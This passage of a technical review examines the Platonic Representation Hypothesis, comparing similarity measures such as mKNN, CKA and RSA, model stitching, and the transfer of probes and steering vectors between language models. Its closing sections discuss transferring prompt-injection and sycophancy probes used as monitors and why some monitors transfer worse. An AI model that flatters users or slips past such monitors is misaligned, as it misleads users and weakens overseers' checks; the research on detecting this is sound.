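In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 picture-caption pairs in two larger collections, or galleries, one with a million pairs from Wikipedia and the other with 15 million from LAION, a dataset of captioned pictures from the web. In the million-pair gallery, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model DINOv2. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

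As the gallery grew and the neighbours got closer, the two models agreed on fewer of them. With k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.135 in the smallest gallery to 0.008 in the largest, which is less than a tenth of one shared neighbour per query. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Koepke and colleagues use a car to illustrate how the models can find different matches that are both good. In a large gallery, the vision model can find another car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

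When k stayed at 1% of the gallery's size, the overlap held steady as the gallery grew. But in a gallery of 15 million, 1% is 150,000 neighbours. A stable score at that setting shows that the models agree on broad categories, but gives little evidence about finer distinctions.

Large galleries don't necessarily produce low mKNN scores, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the two large ones. The score of 0.008 is also far above chance, which is below 0.000001 with 15 million candidates. Measured as a ratio to chance, alignment even grew, from about 14 times chance to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues respond that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a high ratio with about 1% overlap indicates partial, coarse agreement.

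This is also their reply to Gröger and colleagues. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the gallery, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration was coarse. On this view, the surviving mKNN trend and the vanishing CKA trend reflect the same broad overlap. With a million pairs, the capability trend also disappeared at k = 10 and came back when k was 1% of the gallery.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of gallery size more systematically, on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. As the gallery grew, the median mKNN between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Each doubling multiplied the score by about 0.67, compared with about 0.86 for pairs of vision models and 0.99 for copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. The score expected by chance halves with each doubling. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 stayed within 4% of each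 other when k was the same fraction of the gallery.

Shi and colleagues present this as a partial explanation of the collapse, because a fixed k covers shorter and shorter distances as the gallery grows. They are right, but the explanation isn't enough to defend the strong form of the hypothesis, since agreement between the Pythia copies barely fell under the same change of scale. The decline therefore shows that vision and language models agree much less at short range. The change of scale also means that mKNN scores from galleries of different sizes are comparable only if k is the same fraction of each gallery.

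### What the coarse agreement consists of

Koepke and colleagues then looked at what remained, using ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with detailed captions written by a language model. They compared the similarity between vision and language models with the similarity between two good vision models. It was 83% to 92% as high when measured by CKA, and 51% to 58% as high when measured by RSA with rank correlation.

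We would expect this difference from the way CKA weights principal components. Three components carried 80% of the weight. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three in each model, RSA rose to 0.75, and when they restored the others, it fell to 0.55. Each of the smaller components contributed to the structure of its own model, so they weren't just noise. CKA gave them little weight, so it made the two kinds of model look closer than RSA did.

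Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. Some of their figures fit this conclusion less well. Within single classes, where only fine detail can matter, vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the vision yardstick. On the average positions of the classes, they scored 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision models. The shortfall relative to the yardstick was therefore about as large within classes as between them. The fall in mKNN at short range is better evidence that the models differ in detail.

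Scores rose as captions got longer and more detailed but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, even though the longest captions had 500. Missing information in short captions therefore accounts for part of the gap but apparently not all of it.

The original test also pairs each picture with only one caption, although a picture has many possible captions and a caption fits many pictures. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to 12 generated pictures per caption or 11 captions per picture, and standard mKNN fell as they added more of either. If a gallery holds ten pictures for the same caption, a picture's nearest neighbours are mostly the others in that group, while the caption's nearest neighbours belong to pictures outside it. The score would drop even if the two models represented everything alike, so Koepke and colleagues attribute the result to a flaw in the measure and don't treat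 it as evidence against convergence.

### Relations and distances

The Aristotelian argument contrasts mKNN with CKA, but the two measures differ in two ways. mKNN is local and records only which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on numerical distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances, as well as local and global measures that include them.

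Their global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Suppose one model places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 7. Its tree links each input to the next. If another model swaps the positions of the last two inputs, its tree links the second input to the fourth instead of the third. The two trees share two of their three links, so the score is 0.67.

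On the same 204 pairs of models, calibrated tree overlap rose with capability much as mKNN did. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, globally as well as locally.

To bring in distances, they gave each shared link a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

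```
weight = exp( -|log d₁ - log d₂| / t )
```

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models once both are on a common scale, and t sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with t = 1, 0.39 with t = 0.1, and almost 0 with t = 0.01.

| Tolerance t | Share of the mKNN score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
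| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Under the stricter rule, the rise in scores with model capability flattened, both locally and globally. This is more informative than the drop in the scores themselves, which any stricter rule would cause. Local and global alignment differed clearly only under very strict rules. With t = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs still had significant local alignment, while 40.2% had significant global alignment.

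The percentages also give a rough idea of how much the distances differ. We would get nearly the same mKNN column if the lengths of shared links differed by about 17% on average, with many small mismatches and a few large ones. Two models could come within 17% of each other without having learned much in common, because most distances in high-dimensional spaces are similar to begin with.

You et al. therefore support a version of the hypothesis in which relations converge and exact distances converge much less. But it is doubtful that these relations are global. Shi et al. point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example above, two of the three links are of this kind, and only the middle one connects separate groups. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links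 that the two models' trees shared. Tree overlap thus mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968.

The models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but there is no firm evidence that they converge on it. Nearest-neighbour links also make up 84% to 85% of each whole tree, so the remaining links, which connect the tree, were shared about three quarters as often as the nearest-neighbour ones. The overlap in these connecting links beat chance in 93% of pairs halfway through the models and in all pairs at the last layer. Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size. The trend in the BLOOMZ family was positive, at 0.57, but its p-value was 0.23.

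### From distances down to neighbour lists

Shi and colleagues argue that these papers disagree partly because some apply stricter criteria than others to the same models. They call this the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, because in a mathematical lattice, as among these criteria, some items rank above others and some pairs cannot be ranked. The main sequence of criteria, from strictest to most lenient, is as follows.

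| What two models must share | Changes that make no difference | A measure of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | Orthogonal transformations and common shifts | Procrustes distance, centred |
| All distances, up to one scale factor | The above, and isotropic scaling | Linear CKA |
| All squared distances, up to a scale factor and an added constant | The above, and adding one amount to every squared distance | RSA on squared distances with ordinary correlation |
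| The order of all distances | Any distortion that keeps longer distances longer | RSA with rank correlation |
| Each input's ranking of the others | A different distortion of this kind for each input | Triplet similarity index |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | Any change that keeps the lists the same, including some subset shifts | mKNN |

Two models that put all distances in the same order also have the same spanning tree. But models with the same neighbour lists can have different trees, and models with the same tree can have different neighbour lists. CCA can't be ranked among these criteria because it ignores every invertible linear transformation, including uneven stretches that can make models fail even the most lenient criterion. A neighbour list stays the same under a mild stretch only if there is a clear gap between the last neighbour on the list and the next input, and at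 k = 10 the gap in squared distance is typically a few per cent.

The argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies agreement at the top of this table, but the evidence for the hypothesis comes from the bottom row. These two kinds of agreement can differ greatly. For example, if we squeeze the distances in a representation of 1,024 inputs with a participation ratio of 30 until they are all nearly equal, but keep their order, every neighbour list and every spanning tree stays the same. Yet CKA between the original and the squeezed version is only about 0.17.

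Different training objectives can produce such distortions. Shi and colleagues studied two contrastive objectives in an idealised world like the one in the original argument. They proved that, with enough data, models trained on the two objectives agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. If one objective gives two inputs a squared distance D, the other gives them 2(1 - exp(-D/(2t))), where t is a setting of the first objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73, so their ratio shrinks from 4 to about 2.2. The idealised argument therefore holds only if the two models share an objective as well as a world. Even then, convergence would take a great deal of data, since exact agreement on the order of distances among just eight inputs took about 17 billion training examples.

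More data doesn't always make models converge. In a linear autoencoder, a simple network that learns to reproduce its input, two training runs without weight decay never agreed on distances or neighbour lists within the set tolerance at any finite sample size tested. With weight decay, they agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples upwards. Convergence here depended on weight decay, a training detail that appears in the Platonic argument only as one source of simplicity.

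Shi and colleagues found that real vision and language models differ in how they order the distances between inputs. If the models differed only by a distortion that keeps this order, they would share almost everything despite low CKA scores. The study first fitted a straight line between the squared distances of two models, then allowed any increasing curve instead. In the median pair, the curve explained a further 0.04% to 0.12% of the mismatch. Nearly all the rest came from differences in which inputs are further apart. This weakens the versions of the hypothesis in the upper four rows of the table, at least as a description of current models.

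Gröger and colleagues write that global convergence implies local convergence, but this holds strictly only when the geometry is identical. The earlier pair of representations that share only one large component have a CKA of 0.999, yet most of their neighbour lists would differ, because inputs that are close on that component differ mainly in the small, unrelated ones. A high score on either CKA or mKNN therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

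### Fixed layers and the lost CKA trend

The Aristotelian hypothesis relies on the finding that calibration removes most of the CKA trend. Shi and colleagues show that the way the calibration handles layers can cause this removal. Chance CKA varies from layer to layer, so when a researcher calibrates the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance CKA determine the threshold, even if the best match is in other layers.

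Suppose a small model's best CKA score with a vision model is 0.30, and the highest chance level among its layers is 0.05. A larger model's best score is 0.36, but one of its other layers has a chance level of 0.20. Using those chance levels as thresholds, the calibrated scores are 0.26 for the small model and 0.20 for the larger one, so calibration reverses their order. This can happen even if the larger model's best-matching layer is no worse than the small model's. mKNN avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

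Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA score, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | -0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | -0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, and weakened or reversed where the threshold grew about as fast as the score. Calibration changed the trends of mKNN and debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in any family. Debiased CKA measures global structure just as ordinary CKA does, but its chance level is zero in every layer. Its stability is good evidence that the lost trend is at least partly due to chance levels, and not only to the difference between local and global structure.

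The most direct test is to choose the layers in advance. Shi and colleagues compared the models' middle layers, and then their last layers, with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing. In all four families, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction at both depths. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, and I think the evidence supports no more than that. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, so no trend in them could reach statistical significance. Calibrating each LLaMA-1 layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

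In Shi and colleagues' fixed-layer results for the BLOOMZ models, whether larger models looked more or less like vision models depended on preprocessing. With extreme activation values cut off, as in the original paper, CKA and mKNN halfway through the models both rose with model size, with trends of 0.70 and 0.84 after subtracting the average shuffled score. When Shi and colleagues left the extreme values in and only scaled each row to length one, the trends became -1.00 and -0.92. Massive activations are a plausible cause of the reversal, but the experiment didn't isolate them.

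Some other results support a degree of global agreement. As Shi and colleagues recount, Schnaus and colleagues (2026) matched pictures with captions using a single rotation, fitted without paired examples. On average, the true caption ranked behind 15% of the candidates. Guessing would give 50%, and CLIP, which trains on pairs, gets 0.06%. A rotation preserves all distances, so the method could not work unless the two models shared some overall geometry, though evidently only a rough one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models approximately agree, up to a rotation, when it compares their Jacobians, which describe how outputs respond to small changes in inputs. That would also be global agreement, but between Jacobians rather than the activations that the other papers compare.

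### Newer models and better captions

The hypothesis also covers future models, so researchers can test it on models released later. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line to the older models' alignment and benchmark scores and extended it to the newer ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average for every model. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, it did somewhat better than the average. More capable language models were no longer much more similar to DINOv2.

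Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of the problem to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several sets of captions. The correlation between mKNN and the language model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with DOCCI, a set of long, careful descriptions. Calibration didn't change the DOCCI figure. The correlation was still 0.59 after another model cut the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the reason for the difference.

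The two findings are compatible. Herbst and colleagues' 21 models include old and weak ones such as BLOOMZ, and a correlation across the whole range can be positive even if the curve flattens among the strongest models. The correlation also depended on the skill tested. It was 0.73 for school science and not significant for arithmetic word problems. Alignment with vision may therefore track factual knowledge more than general capability.

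Their comparisons are the best available guide to what a score of 0.16 means. With detailed captions, the highest mKNN between separately trained vision and language models was above 0.3, which is higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text encoders, even though those were trained to match each other. Models of the same kind reached about 0.5. Agreement between vision and language models is therefore far from trivial, but well below the agreement between two vision models.

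On the Wikipedia pairs, the agreement peaked in later layers but never in the last ones, so comparing only the final layers would miss some of it. Herbst and colleagues also reduced the language models' representations, which have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, to their leading principal components. About 100 components were enough to keep most of the overlap, but it collapsed when they kept only a few. The shared structure therefore takes up a small part of the representation space, but more than one dominant direction.

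All of these tests used k = 10 and 1,024 pairs, as in the original paper. At this coarse setting, the capability trend holds with newer models and good captions. The tests didn't cover large galleries, where the collapse occurs, and nobody has yet tested the newest models with both detailed captions and millions of candidates.

### Direction and content

Nearly all the measures in this dispute are symmetric, meaning that comparing A with B gives the same score as comparing B with A. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that symmetric scores cannot show whether one kind of model moves towards another. It compares 58 models of 3D shapes, images and text using directional measures, and reports that convergence runs from shapes through images towards language. If so, models would be converging on the structure of language rather than on a neutral representation of the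 world that every kind of model approaches equally.

Even perfect agreement would not prove the hypothesis's claim that the models converge on a representation of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure does not establish what the structure represents. Two models could agree because both picked up the same accidental correlation in their data. In the Wikipedia test, for instance, photographs from one kind of article may look alike and have similarly worded captions. Both models would then group them together, even if neither had learned anything about the objects in the photographs. This would count as a match under mKNN, and null calibration would not expose the problem.

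## Whether similar representations mean similar behaviour

A similarity score is most useful if it predicts how two models will behave. Two earlier results give reason to doubt that it does. Davari and colleagues changed networks' CKA maps almost at will with little loss of accuracy, and Nielsen and colleagues trained student models that were about equally accurate although their last layers differed. But those networks were trained in unusual ways, so they don't show how strongly similarity and behaviour are linked in ordinary models.

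### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi, a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, directly tests whether similar representations mean similar behaviour. It runs 24 similarity measures through six tests, on networks that process graphs, text or images. For the two tests that use behaviour, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed and computed the similarity of every pair of last layers. They then checked whether models with less similar last layers differed more in accuracy, or in the probabilities they gave for individual inputs.

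Three other tests use groups of models with known differences. In the first, some groups learned from true labels and others from partly or wholly random ones. In the second, some groups could rely on a shortcut, a planted feature that gives away the answer, while for others the shortcut was unreliable. In the third, the groups saw different amounts of altered training data. A good measure should find models from the same group more alike than models from different groups. The sixth test compares layers within one network, where similarity should fall as the layers get further apart.

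The table gives results for BERT on film-review sentiment. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The others show how well the groups separate, where 1 means perfect separation.

| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes | RSA | PWCCA | Jaccard neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | -0.06 | -0.14 | -0.23 | -0.33 | 0.17 |
| Difference in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | -0.32 | 0.54 |
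| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Most of these measures correlate moderately with how similar two models' output probabilities are, but hardly at all with how similar their accuracy is. Both can be true because two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly, but the pairs of models it rates as most similar tend to differ more in their outputs than other pairs do.

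No measure does best for every type of data. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images is the Jaccard version of neighbour overlap, which researchers rarely use for them. Preprocessing also affects the results. Two of the 24 measures fit the same Procrustes rotation and differ only in whether they first divide each representation by its norm. For BERT models trained on random labels, the score is 0.49 with that step and 0.86 without it. The overall size of the activations apparently reflects how much a model had to memorise, and dividing by the norm removes that information.

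These results support CKA as a first choice for language models, but every comparison is between classifiers of the same architecture, and nearly all use the last layer. The results therefore offer little guidance on models that write free text, or on models from different developers.

### Agreement on problems that models fail

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 instruction-tuned language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 800 problems drawn equally from tests of school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each problem, they recorded the models' activations at the last token of the prompt. They classed a problem as hard if at most four models solved it and easy if at least ten did, which gave 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones.

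Averaged over all 91 pairs of models, CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. A permutation test with 10,000 iterations gave a p-value below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When Usama and Chang included two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the gap stayed almost the same. They conclude that models converge most on the problems they fail. They suggest that on hard problems, attention spreads over the whole prompt, so the models differ less in how they process it.

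This finding doesn't depend on CKA. mKNN was 0.645 on the hard problems and 0.584 on the easy ones, and SVCCA was 0.847 and 0.793. RBF CKA showed a slightly larger gap than linear CKA. (The main text gives k = 5 for the mKNN figures and the appendix gives k = 10 for the same two numbers, so they count as one check.)

All these measures used the same inputs, however, and the hard and easy groups may contain different mixtures of the four tests. Almost any model can pick up differences in prompt format and length between tests, so the mixture could raise or lower every score. Within single tests, the gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and -0.122 for mathematics. Their plain average is 0.02, less than a third of the gap for the pooled problems. The permutation test can't detect an effect of the mixture, because it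 checks only whether the two groups differ, not why.

Results from untrained networks are another reason to suspect that the prompts contribute to the measured similarity. The same 14 architectures had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Their neighbour overlap was also higher with random weights (0.592 compared with 0.435). Usama and Chang attribute this to the design that all transformers share. But a network with random weights still preserves information about which words two prompts share, so the prompts may contribute as much as the architecture.

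The most direct evidence about behaviour comes from comparing models' answers. For each pair of models, Usama and Chang split the problems into those the two answered alike and those they answered differently. CKA averaged 0.906 when the answers matched and 0.951 when they differed, and it was higher for differing answers in 83 of the 91 pairs. A higher CKA on a set of problems therefore didn't mean that two models were more likely to answer them alike.

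Usama and Chang also argue that models read a problem in similar ways but reach their answers differently. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

This result depends much more on CKA, because Usama and Chang give no mKNN or SVCCA scores for it. A few dominant components that differ between models could alone bring CKA near 0. The study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. All the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so they don't cover any reasoning in its written answer.

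In a third experiment, Usama and Chang applied the correctness probes trained on one model to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, depending on the set of problems. They infer that models share this information without using it. That may be true, but a direction can predict whether a model will be right without playing any part in choosing its answer. The study is good evidence that similar representations don't guarantee correct or matching answers, but weaker evidence that the models reason differently.

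### The choice of inputs

Every similarity score is computed from a set of rows that a researcher has chosen. Its invariances apply only to those rows, so they cannot correct a poor choice of inputs. In the toy data, if we use only inputs 1 and 2, the original diamond and the swapped copy are identical after centring, and CKA and CCA are both 1. If we use only inputs 3 and 4, the original has two separate points and the swapped copy has one, so they share no structure.

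In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured the size of this problem in a case where the right answer is known. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place every vowel on a plane, and phoneticians can measure them from a recording without a neural network. Khaous and Wisniewski averaged each model's activations for every vowel category, computed the distances between categories, and used RSA to compare these distances with those on the plane. They wanted to know how much better pretrained speech models match the plane than simple sound features that involve no learning.

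In English, with up to 28 vowel categories, the advantage being measured was 0.0545. The measurement was then repeated on 500 random subsets of the vowels at each of six sizes. Two subsets of five vowels gave advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the advantage being measured. The number of vowels hardly mattered, since the average advantage changed by only 0.005 between five categories and 28.

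Part of that variation is ordinary noise. Five vowels have only ten distances between them, and a rank correlation over ten numbers is unstable. The noise shrinks quickly with larger sets. Rankings of the 27 representations from two random sets of five vowels correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.93 for two sets of 14 and 0.97 for two sets of 20. Rankings by RSA and by Procrustes distance on English correlated at 0.87, so with 14 or more categories, the choice of measure changed the ranking more than the choice of vowels did. The claim in the paper's title holds for small sets and for the size of an effect, but less well for which model ranks higher.

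Grouping inputs can also raise some representations' scores more than others. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12, the scores of the six weakest representations rose by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. The lead of a strong speech model over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Most comparisons of language models avoid this problem by using one row per text, but researchers still have to choose which texts to include.

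In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) varied the texts that the models read. They used RSA on the second-to-last layer to compare 16 models, from BERT-style encoders to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. In one experiment, one model in each pair read ordinary sentences while the other read altered versions of them. In another, both models read the same unnatural text. Scores can be compared only within an experiment.

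| Experiment | What the models read | Average RSA |
|---|---|---|
| One model's text altered | The same sentences | 0.47 |
| | Sentences and their paraphrases | 0.44 |
| | Sentences and the same words in scrambled order | 0.22 |
| | Sentences and shuffled lists of their content words | 0.21 |
| Both read unnatural text | Lists of real words | 0.38 |
| | Sentences with nonsense content words | 0.34 |
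| | Lists of nonsense words | 0.31 |

The first experiment suggests that the agreement reflects more than vocabulary, because paraphrases preserved it and scrambling didn't. But the models' representations still agreed to a fair degree on lists of nonsense words, which have no meaning. An RSA of 0.3 between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they understand a text in the same way.

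Wu and Khosla also changed one aspect of meaning at a time. Adding or removing a negation, as in "nobody is riding" and "a person is riding", lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, or reversing the order of events, barely changed it. Representations could therefore score high on such sentences and still disagree seriously about who advised whom. Procrustes distance and linear regression ranked these changes in the same order, so using either instead of RSA would not have exposed the gap.

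Agreement between models was also much weaker among nearby texts than among all texts. On web text, RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs, but about 0.10 over only the pairs that were close neighbours in at least one of the two models. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the selection rule lowers the correlation. If two models were unrelated, nearly every pair the rule keeps would be close in one model and at an arbitrary distance in the other, so the correlation would be about -0.6 for very small neighbourhoods, not 0. A second version, which gives nearby pairs more weight instead of selecting them, doesn't have this bias and still showed weaker local agreement. Some of the remaining gap may arise because nearby pairs cover a narrow range of distances, which lowers any correlation.

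### Stitching one model to another

Model stitching tests function more directly than similarity measures do. Researchers freeze the early layers of model A and the late layers of model B, then train a small map between them. If the combined network performs nearly as well as B, then A's activations contain the information B's late layers need, in a form the map can convert.

The result depends on the map's training target, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares several. The map can be trained to match the correct labels, B's own outputs, or the activations that B would have had at the join. The first two targets can be too forgiving, because the combined network may reach the right answer by an unusual route through B's late layers. The third can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that those layers ignore. The paper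 proposes a target in between, where the map is trained to make the combined network reproduce B's activations at every stage from the join to the second-to-last layer.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that stitching can succeed between very different models. They stitched together image classifiers with very different biases, and models that had learned different tasks from different kinds of data. They even stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on handwritten digits or on ImageNet.

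The noise worked because it came in clusters. Suppose each of ten digits has its own cluster of random points. The map only has to send each cluster to a place where the late layers classify it as that digit. An affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift, can send ten cluster centres to any ten targets if the centres span nine dimensions. The noise contains each digit's label but no information about its shape, and the combined network's accuracy measures only whether it gets the label right.

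*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* responds that standard stitching ignores which changes to the input each model is insensitive to. Two classifiers might both label cows correctly, one from the animal's shape and the other from the grass behind it. A network stitched from them would work on ordinary photographs, but photographs of cows on a beach could reveal the difference, so the result of stitching also depends on the choice of inputs.

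*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that training the stitching map on labels with the standard loss is equivalent to minimising the information about those labels that B's late layers could use from B's activations but not from A's. If no such information remains, A is an adequate substitute for B on that task. The proof doesn't cover other tasks, and the result depends on which maps the researcher allows.

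Failed stitching is also hard to interpret, since the training method may be the cause. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that large vision models with different training data and objectives can be stitched reliably, but only with an appropriate training method. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network as a control, to see how much the map learns by itself. It also proves that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching. High alignment therefore gives some assurance that stitching will work, but the noise experiments show that successful stitching doesn't imply similar representations.

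### Moving probes and steering directions

For AI safety, the most relevant test is whether a tool built for one model works on another. The tool may be a probe or a *steering direction*, a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

Reusing one model's coordinates unchanged in a separately trained model rarely works. Bakker and Louizos moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose representations both have 4,096 dimensions. They scored each probe by AUROC, which is how often it rates a random positive example above a random negative one, with guessing at 50%. The average was 63.9% with the raw coordinates and 84.3% when they described each input by its angles to a fixed set of examples.

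Most other studies fit a map between the two models, and probes and steering vectors transfer through different versions of it. Suppose an invertible matrix M turns model A's activations h into model B's. Steering adds a vector v to h, and M(h + v) = Mh + Mv, so the matching vector for B is Mv. A probe with weights w computes the score w · h, and the probe that gives the same score in B has weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw. For example, if M doubles the vertical coordinate, the steering vector (1,1) becomes (1,2), while the probe (1,1) becomes (1,0.5). The two rules agree only when M is a rotation or reflection.

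Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The moved steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own steering directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

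The models seem more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is inconclusive. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The target's own probes were nearly perfect, which makes losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the moved probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better than steering in nine cases. The maps also explained less of the variation in texts about the concepts (13% to 47%) than in neutral texts (48% to 70%), so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than the models.

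Even within one model, the best direction for probing may not be the best for steering. For truthfulness, the direction that made the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, when both had the same side effect on neutral text. A probe that transfers well between models therefore won't necessarily steer either of them well.

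Several studies found that a rotation is enough to map one model's representations onto another's. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* represents each word by the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, then fits a rotation between two language models on some words and tests it on others. The rotation recovered 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. The method also worked from a text-only Llama model to a model that reads both text and images. Adding the rotated difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors to the second model's representation of a dog photograph made it report an elephant. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between models that were each trained on a different language, using the ends of news sentences. The same rotations transferred facts, such as a country's capital,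 from one model to another, although they had been fitted on a different kind of text and at a different position.

More flexible maps have also worked, mostly between small and large models.

- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used affine maps to move steering vectors for the language of a response between two sizes of Gemma 2.
- *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also moved steering vectors from small models to large ones. Its formula adds the map's constant shift to the vector, which should be unnecessary, since the shift cancels when we subtract one mapped activation from another.
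- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map on the unembeddings alone. In most cases, vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects on the 8-billion model.

### Why a better fit can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun tested 30 pairs of models and found that flexible maps fitted activations on neutral sentences better than a rotation did but transferred probes less well. With 20,000 sentences, the flexible maps explained 58% to 66% of the variance in new neutral activations, while a rotation with one overall scale factor explained 41%. The rotation still transferred probes best at every number of sentences they tried.

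Dominant dimensions again explain this. The strongest quarter of the directions contained 97.3% of the variance in neutral text, so preserving the rest does little to improve the fit in ridge regression, which fits a linear map with a penalty on large weights. The regression shrank the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest. But about 20% of the truthfulness probes' squared weight, and about 40% of the mathematics probes', lay outside the strongest quarter. Those directions barely affected the fit score, just as they barely affect CKA.

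A rotation preserves all directions equally, so it keeps more of what the probes use. With 20,000 sentences, the average cosine between a moved probe and the target's own probe was 0.43 for the rotation and 0.07 to 0.14 for the flexible maps. Probes can still transfer well when the cosine is low. With 600 sentences, the mathematics probes kept about 95% of their above-chance performance, even though their cosine with the target's own probes was only about 0.13.

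The choice of neutral text also mattered. For probes that detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), replacing 600 encyclopedia-style sentences with 600 texts from prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89 on an unfamiliar test set. Even 5,000 encyclopedia-style sentences worked worse than the 600 varied texts.

Sycophancy probes transferred less well between models, partly because different models give in to the user on different prompts. On prompts where the user's view contradicted the usual answer, this difference accounted for 98% of the drop in performance for the simplest probes. On the full set of prompts, it accounted for only 31%, and the rest came from a poor match between the directions. A monitor that detects features of the prompt is therefore safer to transfer to a new model than one that predicts the model's behaviour.

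### Whether a score can predict transfer

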